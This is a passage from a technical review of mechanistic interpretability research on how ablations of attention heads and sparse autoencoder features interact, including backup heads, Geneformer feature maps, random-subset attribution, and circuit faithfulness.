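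Gong and colleagues addressed that circularity with a second set of labels made without ablation. They selected heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Five heads met these criteria, including three documented backups. On this set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983, the change in direct contribution scored 0.985, and single ablation scored 0.444, which is worse than chance.

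### Backups in other models

GPT-2 small is the only model with documented backups, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight other models, which have 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each model, they took four induction heads, which help to continue repeated sequences, as the primary set. They used conditional co-ablation to choose ten more heads, then ablated all 14 together. In every model, this damaged the behaviour 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as ablating the primary set with ten random heads.

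The advantage over simpler methods was much less clear. Choosing the ten heads by ordinary single ablation did more damage in three of the eight models, and AtP* did slightly better on average. The test is also poor at identifying backups, because heads that were important before the removal score well too.

Gong and colleagues ran a more specific test in GPT-2 small, with four kinds of primary heads and three prompt forms for each. After the removal, they held each head at its normal output and measured how much repair was lost. Conditional co-ablation agreed with the measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. The method has therefore been shown to work on one well-studied circuit, and its value elsewhere is uncertain.

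### Which backups interact with the name movers

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how each of the eight backups interacts with the three name movers as a group, and found large differences.

| Backup | Effect of ablating it alone | Interaction with the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | −0.36 | +0.60 |
| L10H2 | +0.05 | +0.26 |
| L10H6 | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| L11H9 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| L9H7 | +0.34 | +0.03 |
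| L10H1 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| L9H0 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| L10H10 | +0.11 | −0.02 |

L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are disabled. This is odd, because Wang and colleagues had described all three as behaving like name movers. The two heads with the largest interactions behave differently from name movers. L11H2 harms performance on the task in the intact model and helps only when the name movers are disabled.

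The two studies are compatible at the group level. The eight interactions in the table sum to 1.06, and the corresponding figure from Gong and colleagues is 0.72. But an AUC of 0.941 for all eight heads seems hard to reconcile with three of them barely interacting.

The studies used different ablations. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head writes, including any part that is the same on every prompt, and changes how normalisation rescales the rest. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation to test for this second effect, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983. Replacing outputs with randomly chosen ones from other prompts and positions gave an AUC of 0.961. The kind of ablation therefore does not look like the main reason the results differ, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a more closely matched replacement, from the same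 position in a prompt with the same template.

The two studies differ more in what they measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues record only the logit difference between the two names, while Gong and colleagues score the change in the model's probabilities over all possible next tokens. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect's squared size lies along the difference between the names. A head that raised "Mary" and "John" equally after the removal would score highly in Gong and colleagues' study but have no interaction in Vaidyanathan and colleagues'. The difference in measures is probably the main reason the studies disagree.

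A ranking can also reach 0.941 with a few heads out of place. Gong and colleagues' ranking puts only four of the eight backups in its top eight, and about six in its top 20.

The way heads were labeled as backups may also explain part of the discrepancy. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the 2022 study counted a head as a backup if its direct effect on the logit difference exceeded 2% after the name movers were ablated. A head whose contribution never changed could meet that criterion. Settling this would require applying both measures to the same ablations, one head at a time.

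### A map of 45 pairs

All the double ablations so far leave the rest of the network intact, but the interaction between two heads may depend on which other heads are working. To account for this, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in the same circuit, replacing the outputs of ablated heads with average outputs.

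Ten heads form 45 pairs, and for each pair the other eight heads can be present or absent in 256 combinations. Aghilar and colleagues calculated each pair's interaction in every combination and kept two numbers. *Synergy* is the largest amount by which the two heads contribute more together than separately, and *redundancy* is the largest amount by which they contribute less. Synergy corresponds to a negative interaction between ablations.

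| Pair | Number of pairs | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-Inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

In all three kinds of pair with almost no redundancy, a later head uses the output of an earlier one. Serial overlap would give these pairs synergy even in a linear network, so the map is consistent with the 36 negative interactions but adds no evidence of an AND gate. The map also shows that the sign of an interaction hardly depends on which other heads are present. The duplicate-token and induction heads, by contrast, detect the repeated name in two different ways, so it makes sense that one can substitute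 for the other.

Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but their averages show more synergy than redundancy for both name movers and S-Inhibition heads. The synergy and redundancy scores are also biased upward, because each is the largest of 256 values. A pair whose interaction only fluctuated around zero from one combination to the next would still get nonzero scores for both.

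If a pair really has both synergy and redundancy, its interaction changes sign with the state of the other heads. Pairwise terms alone cannot produce this change, because they make the interaction the same in all 256 combinations. A double ablation in the intact network measures the interaction in only one of those combinations.

### Pairs in different layers of a larger model

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, tried double ablations on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. For each of five pairs of names, a search selected a circuit of up to six heads or MLP layers that restored the right answer when patched at the same time. One head, in layer 25, appeared in all five circuits. In the three circuits that contained both a head and an MLP layer, Khemais set one of each to zero, first separately and then together.

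| Names | Earlier component | Later component | Interaction as a share of the two single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah and Tom | head, layer 19 | MLP, layer 22 | 7% |
| Mary and John | MLP, layer 22 or 23 | head, layer 25 | 12% |
| Alice and Bob | MLP, layer 22 or 23 | head, layer 25 | 33% |

Adding the effects of disabling each component alone would therefore approximate the joint effect fairly well for one pair of components and poorly for another. Three measurements in one model are too few to show which case is typical.

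Khemais looked for a rule to predict the interaction's sign from the two single effects and found none. This is unsurprising, because the interaction depends on how much of the first change reaches the later component and how strongly that component responds, and the single effects don't measure either.

Khemais also compared two additive predictions of the joint effect of ablating a set of components, using five small transformers trained on an artificial task. The test covered 18 sets, each spread over at least two layers, with 80 pairs of inputs per set. The median error was 0.59 logits when adding up the effects of ablating each layer's components separately, and 0.30 when adding up what each component writes directly to the output with everything else frozen.

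The running example shows why the sum of direct contributions can predict the effect of a joint ablation better than the sum of separate ablation effects. When A is 1 and the noise in B and C is zero, A contributes 0.3 directly to C and B contributes 0.4. These add up to the 0.7 that C loses when a researcher ablates both, whereas the separate ablation effects add up to 1.1 because of serial overlap. Direct contributions can still miss part of the joint effect, because they leave out any route from an ablated component through one that the researcher did not ablate.

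## Experiments on pairs of sparse autoencoder features

A single autoencoder has too many features for a researcher to ablate every pair, so most experiments change one feature and measure thousands of features in later layers at once.

### Measuring the effect of one feature on another

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes the procedure for Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells instead of text.

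1. Run the model on one cell and save the activations at every layer.
2. Set one feature's coefficient to zero, leaving the reconstruction error in place.
3. Run the remaining layers from the changed activation.
4. Encode each later layer with its own autoencoder, with and without the change, and subtract.
5. Repeat for other cells, and divide each later feature's average change by its spread across cells.

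The last step gives a statistic called Cohen's d. Kendiukhov counts an effect if d is larger than 0.5 in magnitude and the change has the same sign in more than 70% of cells. These criteria measure how consistent an effect is across cells, not how large it is. A feature that always falls by about 0.01 gets a larger d than one that falls by anything from 0 to 10.

The later layers can change in response, so these are total effects. In one example, a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 affects another in layer 5 (d = −3.84), which affects a cell-division feature in layer 17 (d = −2.66). The first feature also affects the third (d = −2.30), and Kendiukhov calls this a skip connection that bypasses the middle layer. The experiment cannot show a bypass, because the whole effect might pass through layer 5. We also cannot subtract the indirect route, because values of d do not multiply along a path as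 effects per unit do. Here the product would be 10.2, far larger than the total effect.

### Estimating direct links from derivatives

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, estimated direct links in Pythia-70M without running a separate experiment for each. Their nodes are autoencoder features and reconstruction errors. The weight of an edge from u to v estimates how much u affects the output through v:

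weight = (change in u) × (derivative of v with respect to u) × (derivative of the output with respect to v)

Between the residual streams of neighbouring layers, some of u's influence on v passes through attention and MLP nodes m. Marks and colleagues subtract it:

direct derivative = (derivative of v with respect to u) − Σ (derivative of m with respect to u) × (derivative of v with respect to m)

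This is the same subtraction as 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.5 in the running example, but it uses derivatives instead of measured effects, so the result holds only for small changes around one input.

Researchers still use the method on larger models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to 425,984 features across 26 layers. In any one example, 10,700 to 31,100 of these features differ between the two prompts and so get a nonzero score. Attribution graphs built on cross-layer transcoders are a newer alternative.

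Li found that derivatives can miss much of an intervention's effect when an autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of features. Across five pairs of neighbouring layers, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next autoencoder kept in 74–89% of cases. When that happened, the features that entered or left accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in the coefficients, on average. A standard attribution graph misses this change because it holds the set of active features fixed. On one pair of layers, its median error was 0.739, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then selects the top features again, which cut the error to 0.121.

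With an autoencoder that keeps every positive score, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Much of the apparent nonlinearity between features therefore comes from the autoencoder's selection rule, not the network. Exact measurement can also be faster than using either graph. For 48 interventions at one position, rerunning the model's layer took 2.9 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

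### A map of 1.4 million effects

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated 4,065 features in layer 5 of Geneformer one by one, using 20 cells for each, and measured the effects on features in layers 6, 11 and 17. Of about 56 million possible effects, 1,393,850 (2.5%) passed the threshold. The average feature affected 343 others, and 72 features affected more than 1,000 each. Half of the effects were in layer 6 and 18% were in layer 17.

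The map does not yet separate direct links from indirect ones. An effect on layer 11 may pass through layer 6, and the study did not measure the effects of layer-6 features on layer 11, which would be needed to remove that route. Geneformer's autoencoders also keep only 32 features at a time, so some of the 1.4 million effects probably reflect changes in which features are kept, like those Li found.

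### Pairs and triplets in Geneformer

Kendiukhov also ablated features together and divided the joint effect by the sum of the single effects. The average ratio was 0.74 for 20 pairs and 0.59 for triplets. Kendiukhov tested only eight triplets, and seven of them combined features from a single biological pathway. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only seven of 5,000 measurements of how a triplet affected a later feature. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is highly redundant and has no logic gates that need several features at once.

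The ratios do not establish either conclusion, because they compare values of d, and such a ratio can fall below 1 even when the effects add up exactly. Suppose that ablating either of two features lowers a target by m on average, with a standard deviation of s, and that the two changes vary independently from cell to cell. Ablating both lowers the target by 2m on average, with a standard deviation of √2 s. The joint d is √2 m/s, while the separate values add up to 2m/s, so the ratio is 0.71. For three such features, it is 0.58.

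| How the features act | Ratio for pairs | Ratio for triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov's measurements | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Effects add up and vary independently | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Effects add up and vary in step | 1 | 1 |
| The target needs every feature | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Any one feature is enough | above 1 | above 1 |

The match with the second row assumes that d is calculated by dividing by the spread of the changes, as in the earlier Geneformer study. Features from the same pathway are also unlikely to vary independently, and if they tend to vary together, the ratio would be higher. There may therefore be some real subadditivity.

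Ablating both features could have less effect than the sum of their separate effects because one acts partly through the other, since each triplet mixes features from layers 0, 5 and 11. It could also happen because the target's activity cannot fall below zero. If two features each supply 0.6 to a target whose activity is 0.8, ablating either one lowers the target by 0.6, but ablating both lowers it by only 0.8 instead of 1.2.

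The last two rows of the table contradict Kendiukhov's interpretation. As in the earlier examples of AND and OR gates, the joint effect is smaller than the sum when every feature is needed and larger when the features are redundant. Effects above the sum are rare, but this is only weak evidence against this kind of redundancy, because d makes such effects hard to detect. If the changes vary independently, a triplet's joint effect has to exceed the sum of the individual effects by 73% before its d exceeds the sum of the individual d values.

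### Sixteen features in one layer

Like pairs of heads in the same layer, pairs of features at the same layer and token position have no serial overlap. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features at one position and removed random subsets of them. For each prompt, they tested 384 of the 65,536 subsets, used 256 of those to fit two models of the output, and used the models to predict the output for the other 128. The first model has one term for each feature, and the second adds a term for each of the 120 pairs.

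They did this for six behaviours in each of three language models. Predictions from single terms put the subsets in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual outputs. Including pairs raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 cases.

The choice of features also affects how well single terms fit. On subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, single terms left 2% of the variation unexplained. When Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 directions within the space they span, the unexplained share rose to 12%. Additivity held less well for steering on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, where the rank correlation was 0.587 with single terms and 0.779 with pairs.

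These results do not show that single and double ablations of the intact network would predict the other subsets. The random subsets leave out half of the features on average, so each fitted pair term averages the interaction over many states of the remaining features. If any one of three features is enough for the output, every double ablation in the intact network has no effect. But the fitted pair terms are not zero, because the third feature is missing from half of the subsets. The fitted terms can therefore reveal backup features that double ablations miss.

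### Observational scores and the effects of interventions

Researchers often choose which features to ablate or steer by scoring how closely each feature's activity tracks a behaviour. In October 2026, Guo, Li and Chen tested whether these scores predict the effects of intervening on the features (*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*). They used one autoencoder in each of four models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B) and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others.

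The experiments compared two predictions of how changing a feature would alter the log-probability of the correct answer. The first is a regression slope, which uses only observation, and the second is the average derivative, which uses the network's own computation.

| Test | Regression slope | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Median size relative to the actual effect of a small steering step | about 130 to 400 times | 1.00 times |
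| Correct sign for single-feature ablations | 17–35% | 91–97% |

A derivative will match a small enough step, so the ablations are the better test. The sign figures for the slope look worse than they are because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, and the regression, which reads only the last token, predicts zero for any feature active only on earlier tokens. The derivative remained useful for steps as large as a feature's maximum observed activity, but for most features it was badly off at five times that size.

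Guo and colleagues split the error from using the slope to predict the effect of steering into two parts. The first part vanishes if the activations are Gaussian or the network's response is linear. Its median size was 58–92% of the slope, so departures from the linear Gaussian case matter in practice. The second part, with a median size of 41–59% of the slope, comes from omitted variables and can remain even in a linear Gaussian system. For example, suppose two coordinates of the activation are always equal and the output equals the second. A regression on the first gives a slope of 1, but changing only the first doesn't affect the output.

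They also prove that no observational score can determine the effect of an edit that moves the activation in a direction it never varies in naturally. In their tests, nearly all of the typical edit lay outside the observed directions. But they analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, which cover at most ten directions, so larger groups would cover more.

Kendiukhov's first Geneformer study seems to contradict this, but the overlap it reports is about what chance alone would produce. Of the features affected by ablations, 91–95% were also on a list of features that tend to be active together with earlier ones. Kendiukhov treats this as validation of both methods, but the list contained 89–95% of all the features in the layers concerned.

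### Overlapping directions

An experiment on a feature assumes that a researcher can change it without changing others. The 65,536 features that Miller and colleagues use in Gemma 2 2B share a space of 2,304 dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. A bound that Miller and colleagues cite implies that, for the average feature, the squared overlaps with all the others must add up to at least

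65,536 / 2,304 − 1 ≈ 27

where the overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Spread evenly, this would be an overlap of only 0.02 with each other feature, but some pairs overlap much more. Suppose F and G overlap by 0.3, and a later feature responds to G's direction with a strength of 0.5. Removing one unit of F then lowers the later feature by 0.15, even if G's coefficient stays the same. The effect is real, but it comes from how the network stores the two features and does not show that it uses F for this purpose.

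Miller and colleagues proved, for a simplified linear model, an upper limit on the unintended change in the output that grows with the average squared overlap and with the square of the intervention's size. They then trained an autoencoder with a penalty on overlap and fine-tuned the language model around it. In one word problem, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer, 624. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on mathematics problems. But this approach changes the model, so it does not help researchers study an existing model as it is.

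### Reconstruction error as an omitted variable

The part of an activation that an autoencoder leaves unexplained also responds to interventions. When Li set a feature to zero, the features entering and leaving the next layer's selection implied a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the activation, and the reconstruction error shifted to cancel the excess. Li also inserted predicted coefficients into the model while keeping the original reconstruction error. On subject–verb agreement, the margin graph's coefficients were much closer to the true ones than the standard graph's, but inserting them predicted the change in output less accurately, with an average error of 0.285 against 0.146.

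The problem gets worse across layers. Li predicted effects over two successive layers by passing the change through the intermediate features. The error was 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph, hardly better than predicting no change. Passing the full activation through instead reduced the error to 0.053.

An inversion restricted to features would represent this missing influence as a direct arrow from the first layer to the third. Marks and colleagues account for the influence by giving reconstruction errors their own nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. But each error node is a whole vector with no clear meaning, so a path through it explains little.

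### Split and merged features

The list of features also depends on the autoencoder. Li trained several on the same model from different random starting points. Only 20% of the feature directions in one matched a single direction in another, and the rest matched only combinations of directions. Matching features one to one reproduced 22% of the attribution graph, measured by squared size, while allowing combinations reproduced 57%. An arrow between two features in one autoencoder may therefore correspond to several weaker arrows in another.

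The effects of ablation also depend on the autoencoder. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to a single word, which lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and autoencoder. But with one family of autoencoders, LlamaScope, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank in 96–98% of cases, whereas deletions in two other families had more lasting effects. LlamaScope may differ because it spreads a word over several features, so deleting one leaves the others in place.

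An autoencoder feature may have the same direction as a true feature but no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested this in a small artificial model whose true features were known. Of the autoencoder features that matched a true one, 9% had no causal effect in a good autoencoder, and up to 77% had none in a poor one.

### An untested inversion

No published study appears to have inverted a matrix of measured total effects among autoencoder features and tested the result. The subtraction by Marks and colleagues comes closest, but it starts from derivatives instead of measured effects. The Geneformer map would not be suitable because it records d instead of effects per unit and lacks the effects between later layers.

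A suitable experiment would measure the per-unit effects among features in three layers, separately for each input, and invert the matrix of these effects to infer the direct effects. The researcher would then change an early feature while holding all the measured middle-layer features at their normal values, and compare each late feature's response with the inferred direct effect. One run per early feature would test its inferred direct effects on every late feature.

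## Experiments that change many components at once

For 1,000 features, there are 1,000 single interventions, 499,500 double interventions and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets. At 100 runs a second, ablating every feature alone takes ten seconds per input, ablating every pair takes 83 minutes, and ablating every triple takes 19 days. Researchers therefore cannot check a prediction from pairs against all the joint interventions it covers. They can only test it on a sample of larger ablations that were not used to make it.

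### Additive predictions for random subsets

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) made this comparison on a large scale in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. Their units are smaller than attention heads. They are mostly single convolution filters in image classifiers and small groups of weights in language models. Their method, component attribution, treats each input separately.

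1. Set a random few percent of the units to zero and record how far the network prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
2. Repeat this for tens of thousands of random subsets.
3. Fit a linear regression that gives each unit one weight.
4. Use the weights to predict the output for new random subsets, and correlate the predictions with the actual outputs.

| Network | Units | Share ablated | Average correlation |
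|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, large images | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

The regression for ResNet-50 used 100,000 subsets, while ablating every pair of filters would take 258 million runs. The weights worked fairly well for subsets larger than those in the regression. When Shah and colleagues ablated 15% of ResNet-18 instead of 10%, the correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68.

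These results are weaker evidence about single interventions than they seem. A regression weight is a unit's average effect while a random few percent of the others are missing, so it already includes part of the interactions. Shah and colleagues also ran the direct test, which is to add up the effects of ablating each filter alone. For ResNet-50, the correlation for these sums was 0.34, about half that for the fitted weights. Correlation is also a lenient measure, because predictions that were all half the true size would still score 1.

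### Why random subsets can hide backups

A model that accurately predicts the effects of ablating random subsets of features can still miss almost all of the effect of ablating a particular subset. Suppose that any one of three features is enough to keep the output 1 unit higher, and that 100 other features contribute 0.1 each. If a researcher ablates each feature with a probability of 5%, all three interchangeable features are missing in only one subset in 8,000. The best additive model then explains 99.7% of the variation in output across random subsets. But it predicts that ablating just those three features will lower the output by less than 0.01, when the output actually falls by 1.

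Backup heads create the same problem. If researchers ablate a set of heads because they seem to have the same function, they have picked one of the rare subsets on which the additive model fails.

Ablating more of the network at once makes redundancy easier to detect. In the example, the weight of each interchangeable feature is the probability that the other two are missing, which is 0.25% if the researcher ablates 5% of the features and 56% at 75%. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating one head at a time made little difference on most samples, but that scoring heads by ablating more than half of them at once let the researchers account for the behaviour with fewer heads.

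Heavy ablation, by contrast, gives little weight to features that work only together. If the output requires three features to be present, the weight of each is the probability that the other two remain, which is 90% when 5% of features are ablated but only 6% when 75% are.

### Unseen combinations of name movers and backups

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, tested additive predictions on three groups of heads from the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small: the three name movers, the eight backups and the two negative name movers. Erramilli ablated 239 combinations of these heads, fitted models to the results from four-fifths of the combinations and used them to predict the rest. The first model assumes that the effects of the three groups add up, and the others include terms for pairs of groups.

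| Model | Variation explained in unseen combinations (R²) | Average error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.752 | 0.386 |
| With name movers × backups | 0.774 | 0.377 |
| With name movers × negative name movers | 0.887 | 0.259 |
| With backups × negative name movers | 0.754 | 0.386 |
| With all three pairs | 0.907 | 0.236 |

Giving each head its own weight raised the additive model's score only slightly, to 0.759. Erramilli included many combinations with at least two name movers missing, because backups matter most in those cases, so the additive model might have scored higher on an ordinary random sample.

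Adding the separate effects gave a poor prediction when Erramilli ablated whole groups. On one prompt template, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463 and ablating the backups lowered it by 0.350. Ablating both lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of 0.813. If the intact model favoured the right name by 1.5 logits, the additive prediction would leave that name ahead, but the measured drop would put the wrong name ahead.

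The most useful pair term is between the name movers and the negative name movers. Averaged over eight prompt forms, ablating the negative name movers raises the logit difference by 2.270, and ablating the name movers lowers it by 0.304. If these effects were additive, ablating both groups would raise it by 1.966, but it rises by only 0.136. Erramilli explains that the negative name movers suppress names that earlier heads have copied, so they have little to suppress once the name movers are ablated.

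As with the S-Inhibition heads, a linear network could produce the same numbers. It would do so if a route from the name movers through the negative name movers lowered the logit difference by 1.83. The increase in R² from 0.752 to 0.887 therefore shows that the separate effects cannot simply be added, but not that the network is nonlinear.

Predicting other behaviours may not require pair terms. Erramilli predicted how interventions on Qwen-2.5-7B change its tendency to refuse requests. An additive model explained 98.3% of the variation in the effects of unseen interventions, and adding pair terms brought no detectable improvement.

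Whether pair terms are needed also depends on the choice of variables. Erramilli compiled a small transformer that detects the letter A followed by the letter B. An additive model fits perfectly if one of its variables is the finished detector. If the variables describe only the two letters separately, an additive model explains about half of the variation in the detector, and adding the product of the two restores a perfect fit.

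### Searching for a few important interactions

If most interactions are close to zero, a researcher may be able to find the others without testing every pair. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this by writing the output as a sum of Fourier terms:

output with the set R ablated = Σ F(S) × (−1)^(number of members of S in R)

The sum runs over all sets S, and each coefficient F(S) measures one interaction. These coefficients differ from the terms of the Möbius decomposition because each one averages over all the subsets. For three interchangeable features, the Möbius decomposition of the fall in output has only a three-way term. The Fourier version has eight terms of equal size, including one for each single feature, so the redundancy is visible at every level.

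SPEX chooses the subsets using an error-correcting code, of the kind used to repair damaged messages. Each interaction produces its own pattern of sign changes across the chosen subsets, and a decoding algorithm uses that pattern to identify the features involved. Kang and colleagues set the code in their experiments to handle interactions of up to about five features. With 1,000 features, SPEX takes 43,008 runs, less than a tenth of the number needed to test every pair.

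SPEX was tested by hiding words or sentences of the input from a model, not by changing the model's internal components. The table shows the R² for random subsets of the input. The models in the middle columns include every interaction up to the given size, which is feasible only for short inputs.

| Task | Input length | Single terms | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to fours | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
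| Judging film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Judging film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
| Answering from several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Answering from several articles | 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 |
| Answering from several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |

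Pairwise interactions are nearly enough for short film reviews, but not for questions whose answers combine facts from several sentences. For long inputs, SPEX explains more of the variation than single terms alone, but still leaves about a third unexplained. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail if there are many important interactions.

A later method, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), needs about a tenth as many runs. It fits a set of decision trees to the outputs for random subsets and reads the interactions off the trees. This works well when interactions among many features come with interactions among fewer of the same features. In two tasks, removing one feature at a time from the strongest interactions gave smaller sets, more than 80% of which were also among the strongest.

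AND and OR have this property automatically in the Fourier version. The exclusive-or of three features does not, because it has a three-way term but no lower-order terms. In simulations, decision trees did poorly on functions whose large interactions similarly lacked lower-order terms.

Butler and colleagues mostly studied inputs too, but one of their experiments used attention heads. They took the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, set the outputs of 5,000 random subsets to zero, one subset at a time, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions for each. They used the interactions fitted to these results to choose which heads to keep. On 111 other questions, the models pruned this way were more accurate than those pruned using an additive fit. This held in early, middle and late layers.

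Butler and colleagues also found that interactions account for more of the fitted model in late layers, particularly interactions between heads in the same layer. Serial overlap can't explain these same-layer interactions, but they aren't clear evidence of nonlinearity either, because the researchers scaled up the layer's combined output to compensate for removed heads. If half the heads in a layer are missing, each remaining head counts double, so the effect of removing one head depends on how many others are missing, even in a linear network. Measuring accuracy also adds interactions, because an answer changes only when the scores cross a threshold.

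### Scoring whole circuits

Researchers who evaluate a circuit ablate everything outside it, which is a joint intervention on most of the network. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, measure the result as faithfulness:

faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

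A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with everything ablated. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, on tasks that include arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. It then combines the ten values into two scores. The first is higher for circuits that perform well, so leaving out harmful parts such as negative name movers can raise it. The second is higher for circuits that behave like the full model, whether that behavior helps or hurts performance.

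Attribution methods and mask optimisation did best at finding circuits. Attribution methods rank connections by estimates of their separate effects, while mask optimisation adjusts the choice of all the connections together. The success of attribution is good evidence that separate effects can help to pick a set of connections that works well jointly. But the benchmark scores only the chosen circuit's performance, so it doesn't test whether separate effects predict the size of the joint effect.

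Faithfulness can also show whether effects are additive. If they are, the faithfulness of a circuit and that of everything outside it sum to 1. Serial overlap can change this sum even in a linear network. In the running example, C is 0.7 when A is 1 and the noise in B and C is zero. Ablating B leaves C at 0.3, so the faithfulness of A on its own is 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. Ablating A leaves C at 0, so the faithfulness of B on its own is 0, and the two values sum to 0.43 instead of 1.

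### Communities of heads

Knowing which heads can influence one another would narrow down the sets worth ablating. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, estimates this from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. For a component that writes to the residual stream through a matrix W and a later one that reads from it through a matrix R, the strength of the connection is

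C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where the bars denote the size of a matrix. C is high when the first component writes mainly in the directions that the second one reads. Computing it for every pair of components takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B.

Wang then grouped strongly connected heads into communities. One community contains all five known induction heads and two of the three name movers. Ablating it removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier in the text.

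The heads' separate effects might add up to a joint effect this large, so it does not establish an interaction. Similarly, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports that blocking certain attention links in four layers together always had a larger effect than blocking them in any one layer, but this would also happen if each layer contributed a fixed share.

The communities are more useful for choosing experiments. If two heads are only weakly connected, both directly and through other heads, serial overlap between them should be small, so a large interaction would be better evidence of nonlinearity. But even if the weights connect two heads strongly, one may not influence the other on a given input.

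Wang also found two directions in the residual stream that many heads appear to share. Deleting them in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters removed 82–96% of the models' ability to continue repeated sequences. Intervening on a few well-chosen variables can therefore have much of the same effect as disabling many heads.

### Subtracting serial overlap from a joint effect

To test whether a network is nonlinear, a researcher should compare joint effects with a linear network's prediction rather than with the sum of the separate effects. For features, which each have a single value, the test has four steps.

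1. On one input, ablate each feature alone and record the output and all the other features. Divide each response by the change in the ablated feature to get the total effects.
2. Choose pairs and larger sets to test. Include random sets and sets whose members might replace one another.
3. Predict each joint effect from the total effects.
4. Run the joint ablations and subtract the predictions.

The prediction uses the formula for joint interventions in a linear system:

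predicted change in output = T_uJ (T_JJ)⁻¹ δ_J

Here u is the output, J is the set of ablated features, and δ_J lists how much the ablation changes each of them. The inverse removes the serial overlap, so whatever remains after the subtraction comes from nonlinearity.

In the running example, suppose A is 1 and the noise in B is 0.2, so B is also 1. The table shows what happens to C when a researcher ablates A and B. In the second row, the formula for C has an added product. In the third row, A does not affect B, and C is 1 if either A or B is active.

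| Value of C | Sum of separate falls | Linear prediction | Actual joint fall | Interaction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3A + 0.5B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.3A + 0.5B + 0.2AB | 1.6 | 1.04 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.04 |
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The interaction in the second row is large, but nearly all of it is serial overlap. The product adds little to the remainder because ablating A already removes most of B. A small remainder therefore means that nonlinearity hardly matters for that ablation on that input, not that the network is linear.

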